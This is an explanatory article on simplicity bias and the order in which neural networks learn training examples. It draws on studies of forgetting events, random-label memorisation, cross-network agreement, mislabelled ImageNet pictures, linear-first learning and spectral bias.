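# Simplicity Bias and the Order of Learning in Neural Networks

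## What does it mean for a network to learn an example?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to learn simple functions or features before complex ones, or instead of them. Learning order is the sequence in which a network comes to classify the examples of a dataset correctly and keeps doing so. Researchers study the two together because of two observations. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that networks trained separately on the same real dataset get largely the same examples right early and the same ones late. Networks also seem to learn simple patterns before they memorise individual cases, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) argues. An example's history during training can also hint that its label is wrong or its content ambiguous, which is the idea behind the plots known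 as data maps.

### Training a classifier

A labelled example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, the answer someone has recorded for it. CIFAR-10, a collection used in many of the experiments, holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, each labelled with one of ten classes (airplane, cat, frog, ship and so on). A classifier is a function that assigns a label to any input of the right form, including inputs that weren't used to build it. A neural network classifier passes the pixel values through layers of arithmetic, governed by a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and outputs a probability for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability.

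The loss measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave the recorded label. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.30 on every picture, and a probability of 0.99 on the recorded label gives a loss of 0.01. Loss and correctness usually move together, but they are not quite interchangeable. If the network gives a cat picture 0.40 for "cat" and spreads the rest thinly over the other nine classes, its answer is correct and the loss is 0.92. If it gives 0.45 for "cat" and 0.50 for "dog", its answer is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80.

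Training means changing the weights to reduce the average loss. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the program draws a small random batch of examples, computes which way to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats with the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so an epoch takes 391 steps with batches of 128. The standard run in *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) is 100 epochs, or about 39,000 steps at that batch size. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and a number called the seed fixes both. Runs that differ only in seed end with very different weights, which is why agreement between them is interesting.

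The other 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures are test data, which the network never trains on. A network generalises when its success on the training pictures carries over to the test pictures.

### Two dates for the same event

Suppose that after every epoch somebody notes, for each training example, whether the prediction matches the label. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, call a change from wrong to right a learning event and a change from right to wrong a forgetting event. One can date the learning of an example by its first correct prediction. One can also date it by the epoch from which it stays correct until training ends, and this is the definition that Hacohen and colleagues and Wu and colleagues use, as does *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022). Here are three invented examples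 over ten epochs:

| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | First correct | Correct to the end from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 2 | 8 |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 | 4 |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 1 | never |

The examples are learned in the order C, A, B if we go by first correct prediction, and in the reverse order if we go by lasting correctness. To find the lasting date, Wu and colleagues go along the row and keep the first epoch of the current unbroken run of correct marks, replacing it with T + 1 at every error, where T is the number of epochs. C therefore scores 11. They then add the example's average loss over training to break ties between examples with the same epoch. A weakness of the lasting date is that it depends on when training stops. C would have come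 first if training had ended one epoch earlier.

How often the two dates differ depends on the data. Toneva and colleagues counted forgetting events over five seeds. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, 91.7 per cent of the training examples were "unforgettable", meaning that in all five runs the network never got them wrong after first getting them right, so the two dates coincide. On CIFAR-10 the figure was 31.3 per cent. These shares are, if anything, too high, because the experimenters checked an example only when it came up in a batch and would have missed lapses in between. Examples learned earlier tended to be forgotten less often, but the rank correlation between the time of an example's first correct prediction and its number of forgetting events was only 0.56, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This matters for the work of Arpit and colleagues, who treated the examples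 that were right after one epoch as the easy ones and, as Toneva and colleagues point out, did not examine whether the networks later forgot them.

Both dates depend on the recorded label. If an annotator has labeled a cat as a dog, the network counts as having learned the picture when it predicts "dog". *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) instead compares each prediction with the network's own final prediction, so an example is learned when the prediction settles. This gives a date even to examples the network never gets right.

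On any of these definitions, how early a network learns a picture depends on the rest of the training data, not on the picture alone. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a test of this on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The experimenters trained a network eight times, stopping each run when it classified half the training set correctly. They called a photograph "super easy" if all eight runs classified it correctly and "super hard" if none did. Then they trained a new network of a different design on one photograph alone. Super hard photographs took 40.76 steps on average and super easy ones took 43.12, so the hard photographs were no harder to learn without the rest of the dataset.

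### The random-label puzzle

Much of the interest in learning order goes back to an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained standard image networks using the same settings as for the original labels. The random labels had no relation to the pictures. The percentages below come from runs without regularisers, which are techniques for discouraging overfitting.

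| Network | Weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | true | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | true | 100.0 | 50.51 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | random | 99.34 | 10.61 |

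Guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. The networks had memorised tens of thousands of meaningless labels, which took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true ones.

This was a puzzle under the older account of generalisation, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out for non-specialists. That account rests on capacity, roughly how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. A straight line cannot separate arbitrarily labelled points, so if a line does separate a large sample of cows from camels, that is good evidence of a real regularity. A good fit is no such evidence if the class could have fitted any labels, and these networks can. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to fit every possible labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 at full size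 that is 103,072 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many.

In the random-label runs, SGD reached functions that fit pure noise, so it is not confined to a small, well-behaved part of what the weights could express. Regularisers helped on true labels, but they were hardly the source of the network's success. With random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, the Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05 per cent, against 85.75 without them. The architecture, the number of weights and the training procedure were the same for true and random labels, so none of them alone can account for a difference of 76 points in test accuracy. The explanation has to include the data and what training does with it.

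One possible explanation is that SGD learns patterns shared by many examples before it fits individual examples. With true labels, these patterns would already cover most of the data when the network began fitting odd cases, whereas with random labels the network could do little except memorise. This explanation is incomplete because it only concerns early training. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks until they fitted all the training data, so something must also keep the later memorising from spoiling the patterns learned earlier.

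*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) uses an approximation from statistical physics to follow a network with m hidden units as it trains on noisy synthetic data. From a suitably small initialization, the network learns the relevant features in a time that does not grow with m, and serious overfitting begins only at times proportional to m. The test error then rises and the network loses the features, so learning them first helps only if training stops in time. However, Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit from stopping early on CIFAR-10, so the model cannot fully explain training on real images.

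A related answer is that among the many functions that fit the training data, SGD finds a simple one. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this answer seems credible because of the older account but lacks the theorems that supported it. Those theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable result for the simplicity of a single function, and what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the function. Zhang and colleagues had already run into a similar difficulty with linear models, where SGD converges to the solution with the smallest weight norm, a natural candidate for simplicity. When they fitted MNIST this way, better preprocessing of the images raised the norm from about 220 to 390 but lowered the test error from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent.

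### Three claims under one name

"Simplicity bias" and "easy things first" cover at least three claims. The first is that a network classifies some examples correctly earlier than others, and that these are the same examples in every run. The second is that the function the network computes early in training, taken over all inputs, is simpler than the function it computes later. The third is that at convergence, when further steps hardly change the loss, the network still relies on simple features even where more complex ones would predict the labels as well or better. Baldock and colleagues list the early learning of easy examples and the early appearance of simple functions as separate phenomena before trying to connect them. Theodosis's lecture notes, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, likewise treat the timing of simple features separately from the cases where SGD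 gets stuck on a simple classifier and never reaches a better one.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 pictures labelled "cow" and 1,000 labelled "camel". Of the cows, 950 stand on grass and 50 on a beach; of the camels, 950 stand on sand and 50 on grass. Background colour is one of the simplest features of a picture, and it gives the right label for 1,900 of the 2,000. The animal's shape gives the right label for all of them but is much harder to extract.

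Suppose a network first learns to classify by colour. It gets the 1,900 typical pictures right early and the other 100 late, so it learns the examples in an order, and the first function it learns is simple. Training can still end in two ways. The network may keep the colour rule and memorise the 100 exceptions one by one, or it may learn to use shape and stop relying on colour. Either way, it ends up classifying every training picture correctly, and the rows of correct and incorrect marks may be identical. Test data from the same source would not distinguish the two outcomes well, since 95 per cent of those pictures also have the usual background, but new pictures of cows on beaches would. If the network labels those cows as camels, colour was a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not for the intended reason.

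If all the animals stand in front of the same grey wall, with 900 of the cows side-on and 100 facing the camera, a network may get the side-on cows right first merely because there are nine times as many of them. It would then learn some examples before others without having learned a simple feature first, since the outline of a cow is not simple. *Position* (2026), a paper on why a science of AI should study training dynamics, raises the more general possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often. This could look like a bias towards simple patterns because frequent patterns tend to be simple, either in nature or because of how people collect data.

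The reverse case is also easy to construct. Suppose brightness, colour and sharpness each predict the label for a different 70 per cent of the pictures, and one run starts with brightness while another starts with colour. Every run learns a simple feature first, but different runs learn different pictures first.

The literature has no agreed definition of "simple." *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent, including how slowly a function's output varies as its input changes and how many flat pieces the function divides the input space into. A network could become more complex by one measure but not by another.

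Whether the network still uses the colour rule at the end of training may also depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression and scores a rule by the length of its description plus the length of whatever must be added to recover the labels. A list of 100 exceptions to the colour rule may well be shorter than a description of the shape of a cow. In a dataset a thousand times larger, the list is a thousand times longer but the description of the shape is no longer than before, so the shape rule has the shorter total. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that the features networks selected followed the same path as those of an ideal compressor. They also identify conditions in which more data does harm, because a complex but unreliable cue then saves more length than its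 description adds.

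## Do separately trained networks learn the same examples first?

Arpit and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP) 100 times, for one epoch each time and with a new seed. An MLP is a plain network in which every unit of one layer feeds every unit of the next. For each of 1,000 examples, they measured how often the 100 networks got it wrong. If every example had the same 50 per cent chance of a correct answer, the error rates would still vary by chance, but nearly all would lie between 35 and 65 per cent. The error rates on real data varied much more. The networks consistently classified many examples correctly and others incorrectly.

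When Arpit and colleagues replaced the inputs with random numbers, the error rates varied about as much as they would by chance if every example were equally hard. When they kept the real inputs and randomised the labels, the error rates varied less than on real data but more than chance alone would produce. They take this as a sign that the networks used some shared patterns even though the labels were meaningless.

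In a longer experiment, Arpit and colleagues gave between 20 and 80 per cent of the training examples random labels. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked while the network was still getting many training examples wrong, then fell as the network fitted the rest. The network had learned what the correctly labelled examples have in common before it fitted the random labels.

They also tracked how intricate the learned function was. For each held-out picture, they searched for a slightly altered copy that the network classified differently, with no pixel value changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. The critical sample ratio is the share of pictures for which this search succeeds. It is a lower bound on the true share, because the search can miss altered copies. A high ratio means that many pictures lie very close to a boundary between classes, so the boundaries are dense. The ratio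 rose during training, most of all as the network moved from learning the real patterns to fitting the false labels.

### Agreement at every epoch

Hacohen and colleagues followed whole training runs. They train N networks of the same design and stop to compare them after each epoch. The true-positive agreement, or TP-agreement, of an example at epoch e is the share of the N networks that classify it correctly at that epoch:

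TP-agreement(x, y) at epoch e = (number of networks i with fᵢ(x) = y) / N

Here x is the input, y is its recorded label, and fᵢ(x) is the prediction of network i. TP-agreement is the fraction of networks that predict the recorded label for a single example, unlike accuracy, which is computed for one network over many examples.

The distribution of TP-agreement over the dataset helps show whether networks have learned the same examples. If five networks each classify 60 per cent of the examples correctly, they might all have learned the same 60 per cent, or each might have learned its own 60 per cent independently of the others.

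| Networks correct | TP-agreement | Examples, if independent (%) | Examples, if order is shared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 23.0 | 0 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 34.6 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 25.9 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 7.8 | 60 |

If the networks learned examples independently, the fraction of networks that classify each example correctly would form a single hump around their accuracy, and the hump would move right as training goes on. With a perfectly shared order, there would be two peaks, at 0 and 1, and examples would jump from the first to the second during training. Hacohen and colleagues measure how close a distribution is to having two peaks as its kurtosis minus its squared skewness minus 1, where lower means closer. The shared column scores 0 and the independent column 1.6, and with many independent networks the score approaches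 2.

Researchers trained 27 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image network, on ImageNet and looked at the share of networks that classified each picture correctly. Before training, the distribution of these shares had a single peak around chance level. Within a few epochs it had split into two peaks, and it stayed split as pictures moved from one peak to the other. Random answers generated with the same accuracy as the networks produced a single peak throughout. When the networks misclassified a picture, they also tended to give the same wrong answer.

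Agreement at each epoch doesn't quite establish an order, since the networks could all learn and forget the same examples together. Hacohen and colleagues therefore also observe that a network rarely misclassifies an example again once it has learned it. This seems too strong for single networks. Toneva and colleagues recorded forgetting events for most CIFAR-10 examples. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and found that, on average, 12.37 per cent of its decisions on held-out images changed from one epoch to the next, even when accuracy hardly changed. The order is clearest in averages over many networks.

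An example's accessibility score is its TP-agreement averaged over all epochs, so an example that every network learns early scores close to 1 and one that no network ever learns scores 0. A picture whose TP-agreement over five epochs is 0, 0.4, 1, 1 and 1 scores 0.68, while one with 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8 scores 0.20. To check that the score reflects when networks learn an example, Hacohen and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 pictures by accessibility and found the epoch from which each of 20 networks classified each picture correctly until the end of training. These epochs varied relatively little between networks.

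Hacohen and colleagues used each picture's accessibility score to compare groups of networks trained on ImageNet. The scores from two groups of ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, another strong convolutional design, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and weaker one. The stronger networks first learned the pictures that AlexNet also learned, and ResNet-50 went on to learn others after AlexNet had stopped improving.

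The result held beyond ImageNet, on every real dataset Hacohen and colleagues tried, from handwritten digits to faces. It also held when they changed the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, depth or width, and in 100 text classifiers trained to predict the programming language of a question on Stack Overflow, a programming help site. They also divided a training set into parts and trained a group of networks on each. Although the groups shared no training examples, they learned the test pictures in a similar order.

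### Where the shared order disappears

Hacohen and colleagues then looked for cases where networks learn successfully but in different orders, to test whether SGD imposes a common order regardless of the data.

The shared learning order seems to depend on the data, since it can disappear when only the data changes and the networks and training method are of the usual kind. Networks trained on shuffled labels still memorised the dataset, but in different orders. The shared order also vanished on artificial data whose classes were overlapping Gaussian distributions (clouds of points with a bell-shaped density). It largely vanished on pictures of Gabor patches, which are small striped patterns that fade towards the edges.

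To test whether any learner would begin with the typical examples in a real dataset, Hacohen and colleagues kept the real pictures but replaced the networks with AdaBoost. AdaBoost builds a classifier by adding weak ones, here linear classifiers, one at a time, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. The order in which it learned the pictures correlated with the networks' order at only 0.35 when it worked on pixels, and at 0.05 when it worked on features computed by a pretrained network. Hacohen and colleagues conclude that the shared order arises only when neural networks are trained on real data.

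I would expect AdaBoost to be an unusually unfavourable comparison, however, because it is built to chase its own errors.

 

*When Deep Classifiers Agree* (Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues, 2021) cites a result by Mangalam and Prabhu that networks first learn the examples that other shallow classifiers, namely random forests and support vector machines, also get right. So although the low AdaBoost correlations show that not every learner follows the same order, there may still be a good deal of overlap between networks and simpler methods.

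Studies disagree about the random-label control. Pliushch and colleagues trained five DenseNets on CIFAR-10 and used a stricter measure of agreement: the number of pictures that all five classified correctly, divided by the number that at least one did. With true labels, they confirmed the earlier result, and it held across four network designs of very different strength. With random labels, agreement grew more slowly but still rose clearly above the minimum possible given the networks' accuracy, which they say contradicts Hacohen and colleagues.

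That minimum is a lenient standard. If five networks are each right on 80 per cent of the pictures, there could be no picture that all five get right, so the minimum is 0. If their errors were independent, all five would be right on about 33 per cent. Pliushch and colleagues report that agreement in their experiments generally exceeds this higher level too. They also cite Maennel and colleagues, who found that networks trained on random labels aligned their weights with the principal components of the inputs, the directions in which the inputs vary most. This could give separate runs something in common. A weak shared tendency under random labels would fit both the result of Pliushch and colleagues and the one-epoch experiment of Arpit and colleagues, and it might be too weak to produce two clear peaks.

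The result of the Gaussian control also depends on how the noise is made. Meding and colleagues made pictures of pure Gaussian noise in 100 classes that differ only in the standard deviation of the pixel values, which is 1 in class 1, 2 in class 2 and so on. Neighbouring classes become harder to tell apart as the standard deviation grows. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, falls from 0.32 per pixel value between classes 1 and 2 to 0.0004 between classes 50 and 51. Networks trained on these pictures agreed strongly about which ones they got right. A shared pattern of success therefore doesn't require natural images. It may be enough that some examples are much harder than others for any network of this general kind.

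### Trivial, impossible and mislabelled pictures

Meding and colleagues asked how much of the agreement between networks comes from pictures that are too easy or too hard for them to differ on. They trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 on ImageNet, changing the seed, the optimiser, the order or amount of data, the length of training and in some cases the architecture, and compared the finished networks on the 50,000 validation pictures. All 13 classified the same 48.2 per cent of the pictures correctly and the same 14.3 per cent incorrectly, so they differed in whether they were right only on the remaining 37.5 per cent.

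The networks averaged 69 per cent accuracy. If thirteen networks with that accuracy made errors independently, they would all be right on about 0.8 per cent of the pictures and would almost never all be wrong. Meding and colleagues call the actual pattern dichotomous data difficulty. They call pictures that every network gets right "trivial" and pictures that every network gets wrong "impossible". They repeated the comparison with 11 models chosen to be as different as possible, including a vision transformer (which processes a picture as a sequence of patches), a recurrent network and CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. When one model was allowed to dissent, 46.0 per cent of the pictures were trivial and 11.5 per cent were impossible.

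These figures measure how finished networks perform on held-out pictures, not the order in which they learn, but they affect how to interpret the correlations between accessibility scores. A picture that every network gets right from the second epoch scores near 1 in every group, and a picture that no network ever gets right scores 0 in every group. A dataset with many pictures of both kinds will produce a high correlation even if the groups learn the remaining pictures in unrelated orders.

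To see whether networks also agree on the pictures between trivial and impossible, Meding and colleagues used error consistency (κ). It is 0 when two networks are right or wrong together no more often than their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 when they always are. On all the pictures, κ was around 0.7, whether the networks differed in architecture or only in random details of the graphics hardware. For two networks of 69 per cent accuracy, that means being right or wrong together on 87 per cent of pictures, compared with 57 per cent by chance. After the experimenters removed the trivial and impossible pictures, κ fell sharply, in many cases nearly to zero.

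The procedure itself causes part of this fall. With only two networks, the removal would leave exactly the pictures that one network gets right and the other gets wrong, so κ would be negative however similar the networks were. With 13 networks the distortion is smaller, but it remains. Meding and colleagues correctly reply that any two networks could still have agreed on the remaining pictures, but a cleaner test would select the pictures with one set of networks and measure κ on another.

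Wrong labels could also explain some of the agreement between networks, because good networks will all be marked wrong on a mislabelled picture. Meding and colleagues thought this a minor factor, because an automatic search had estimated that about 6 per cent of the validation labels were wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used a better measure, a complete relabelling of the validation set by people, which found 11.1 per cent of the original labels wrong. All 66 classifiers in the study, which were trained on ImageNet labels and included vision transformers, got the same 1,892 pictures wrong. Among those for which the relabelling reached a decision, 61 per cent had a wrong label. Another 26 per cent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a network might reasonably name a different one. Only 11 per cent showed a single, correctly labelled object.

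The pictures that all 66 classifiers get wrong make up 3.8 per cent of the set, a more extreme selection than the impossible pictures of 2021, which made up 14.3 per cent. Guo also measured milder selections. Among the quarter of pictures that one ResNet-50 gets wrong, 28 per cent are mislabelled, and among the 10.8 per cent that a particular set of four models gets wrong, 41.4 per cent are. By interpolation, somewhat over a third of the impossible pictures in the earlier work were probably mislabelled. Label errors are therefore far more than a minor influence, but removing those pictures would still leave roughly 9 per cent of the validation set that every network gets wrong. It would also leave the trivial pictures, the 48 per cent that every network gets right, which contribute more to the agreement than the label errors do.

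The agreement between networks is inflated but not illusory, because the trivial and impossible pictures do differ in real ways. Nine people who saw pairs of one trivial and one impossible picture correctly picked the impossible one 81 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, networks averaged 64 per cent accuracy on pictures that people judged to have a clear main object category and 37 per cent on those without one. Accuracy was 34 per cent on pictures with very odd presentation, such as a strange viewpoint, and 61 per cent on those with normal presentation. Still, agreement on most of a benchmark does not show that two networks have learned nearly the same function.

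### Single runs and newer networks

A correlation of 0.99 between groups is also weak evidence about any one network. Averaging reduces the random variation between runs. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, scores that correlate at only 0.5 between single runs would correlate at 0.95 between averages of 20 runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) measured this variation in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*. They trained 40 copies of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and computed a range of difficulty scores, including the epoch from which an example stays correct. When they ranked the 50,000 training pictures by their average score over five runs, and again using five other runs, the typical picture moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, depending on the score.

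The scores nevertheless measured much the same thing. A single component, which Kwok and colleagues interpret as a common notion of difficulty, accounted for about 85 per cent of the variation across them. But the scores also depended on architecture. For most kinds of score, a simple classifier given the scores of eight well-chosen pictures could distinguish without error between a ResNet and VGG, an older convolutional design. These eight pictures were visibly harder than the ones whose difficulty stayed the same across architectures. Baldock and colleagues had found a similar pattern in prediction depth, the number of layers an example passes through before the network's eventual answer can be read off. Prediction depth was highly consistent between seeds and between two convolutional designs, but less so between those designs and an MLP.

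More recent work extends the comparison to fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset is trained further on another. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on retinal scans and on photographs of birds, with ten seeds each and the same training examples throughout. They estimated how readily the network forgot each example after first classifying it correctly. These estimates correlated at 0.37 to 0.59 between two runs of the same architecture. The correlation between the two architectures was 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds.

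These numbers are lower than 0.99, but they compare single runs, and they measure forgetting rather than when examples are learned. More than half of the examples were never forgotten, so the estimate can rank only the rest. The gap between architectures is harder to explain this way, because both comparisons use single runs on the same data. It suggests that convolutional networks and transformers differ more in which examples they forget than we would expect from the ImageNet correlations between convolutional designs.

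Newer models also agree in their internal representations. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) compares how a pool of supervised vision models represents each ImageNet picture. The pictures that the models represent most alike are unambiguous and typical of their category, while those they represent differently tend to be cluttered, ambiguous or atypical. This fits the finding that models agree on the trivial pictures, but the paper studies trained models, not the course of training.

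It is harder to say what the early pictures have in common at the level of pixels, and they are evidently not always the visually plain ones. Pliushch and colleagues compared the order of learning with several image statistics. On Pascal, a collection of everyday scenes, networks first learned pictures with large objects, few distinct regions and low entropy, which here means little variety in brightness. On ImageNet the direction reversed, and networks first learned pictures with more regions and higher entropy, although the differences were small. On CIFAR-10 the correlations were marginal. Even the strongest result, a correlation of 0.88 for entropy on Pascal, should be treated with caution because it compares two curves over the epochs of training, and two quantities that both drift upwards will correlate whether or not one explains the other.

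## In what sense is what comes first "simple"?

Basic image statistics do not reliably identify the images that networks learn early, so many researchers have instead studied the function the network computes. They have found that this function is simple early in training by several measures.

### Linear first

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by whether the total passes a threshold. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested whether networks begin by learning something like a linear classifier. A network and a linear classifier can be equally accurate but correct on different pictures, so they devised a measure of how much of the network's success a linear classifier accounts for.

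Write Y for the label, F for the network's prediction and L for the linear classifier's prediction. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label. With two equally common classes and errors spread evenly between them, it is 0 at 50 per cent accuracy, 0.19 at 75 per cent, 0.53 at 90 per cent and 1 at 100 per cent. The conditional version, I(F;Y|L), is what the network's prediction still adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. The performance correlation is the difference between the two:

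μ(F;L) = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

If μ(F;L) equals I(F;Y), the linear classifier accounts for everything the network gets right beyond chance, even if the two sometimes disagree. Suppose a network copies a linear classifier but flips its answer on 20 per cent of the pictures, chosen at random. Once we know the linear classifier's answer, the network's answer adds no information about the correct label.

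Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks on four two-class tasks and computed the ratio μ(F;L)/I(F;Y) at the step where the network first matched the best linear classifier. For comparison, they replaced the linear classifier with a random one of equal accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the network's. One task arbitrarily splits the CIFAR-10 classes into the first five (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer) and the last five (dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). The "sinusoid" task is synthetic, and its labels follow a straight boundary with a ripple in it.

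| Task | Best linear accuracy (%) | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 vs 5–9 | 87 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals vs objects | 75 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first 5 vs last 5 | 58 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sinusoid | 80 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for "first 5 vs last 5", but the appendix lists those values for animals and objects. The appendix is probably right. If the network and the random classifier are each correct 58 per cent of the time and err independently, the formula gives a share of about 0.03. Both would need an accuracy of about 78 per cent to reach 0.31. The same calculation for MNIST gives 0.52, which matches the table.

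On either version, a linear classifier explains most of the early performance, and far more than we would expect from its accuracy alone. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on the "first 5 vs last 5" task, so the experimenters chose theirs by fitting it to the network's own early predictions. This result needs a little more caution because that choice favours the linear explanation, although they measured the result on test pictures.

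After this first phase the network improves in ways that no linear classifier can match, but the performance correlation stays level, even when training continues until the network fits every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that the network retains the linear part. They also prove this for a simplified linear model. In that model, one coordinate of each input gives the right label with probability 1 − p, and each input has a second non-zero coordinate that almost no other example shares. If training starts near the rule that uses only the shared coordinate, SGD fits all the training data, including the examples that rule gets wrong, and the model still classifies a proportion 1 − p of new examples correctly. This is because it fits the exceptions using coordinates that are almost always zero in new examples. This is one way late memorising could leave early learning intact,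 unlike in Montanari and Urbani's two-layer model, where overfitting eventually destroys the learned features.

"Linear first" means that early in training, a linear classifier explains the network's predictions well on inputs like those in the dataset. Elsewhere in the input space, the network's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes from one class to the other, may still be far from linear. In one demonstration, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small network on points lying almost along a line. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier explained the network's predictions well, even though the network's boundary was very far from straight in regions away from the training data.

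Nakkiran and colleagues applied the same method to richer classifiers, training an 18-layer ResNet on the "first 5 vs last 5" task and comparing it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. At first each of the smaller networks accounted for nearly all of the ResNet's performance, and then their contributions levelled off one after another. The stages were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks than for the two-layer one. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the number of layers may be a poor measure of complexity, and they leave open what the right measure would be.

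### Low frequency first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, describe simplicity in terms of frequency. They found that deep networks are faster to learn low-frequency functions, which vary over long distances without local fluctuations. This tendency is called spectral bias, and *Position* also cites Xu and colleagues for it.

Frequency here is a property of the function from inputs to outputs. If one picture is gradually changed into another, the function has a low frequency along that path when its output changes slowly from "cat" to "dog", and a high frequency when its output flips back and forth many times. This is different from frequency within an image, which describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Fine stripes have a high image frequency, and a clear sky has a low one.

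A function can have a low frequency itself while responding only to high frequencies in an image, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a function that multiplies a picture by a fine checkerboard pattern and adds up the result responds only to the finest detail. But it is linear, so its output changes steadily as the picture changes and its own frequency is low. Another function might measure average brightness in thousandths and output 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones. It ignores all detail, since average brightness is the lowest image frequency, but its own frequency is high because its output flips each time the average changes by a thousandth.

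*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) has a formal version. Let f* be the function that training is heading towards and fₜ the network's function after t steps. The remaining error can be written as a sum of component functions φᵢ, ordered from low frequency to high:

fₜ − f* = Σᵢ αᵢ(t) φᵢ

Spectral bias means that the coefficients αᵢ(t) shrink faster for low-frequency components. When the input is a single number, the components can be sine waves. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that the time to learn a wave of frequency k grows as k², so ten times the frequency takes a hundred times as long. The network's design can create exceptions. A two-layer network without bias terms, which are adjustable constants added to each unit's input, cannot represent a wave of frequency 3,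 even though such a wave looks simple.

Pictures have thousands of input numbers, so sine waves along one axis are not enough to describe functions of them. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) study inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where spherical harmonics replace sine waves and their degree replaces frequency. They prove that very large networks learn the lower degrees more easily. The harmonics of degree 1 are the linear functions, so in this setting learning low frequencies first also means learning linear functions first.

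Real pictures seem to lie near a thin, curved surface, often called the data manifold, within the space of possible pixel values. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn as this surface becomes more complicated. A function that varies slowly over the whole space of inputs can vary quickly along the surface. Similarly, a road that winds back and forth across a hillside can rise and fall many times, even though the hill's height changes only gradually.

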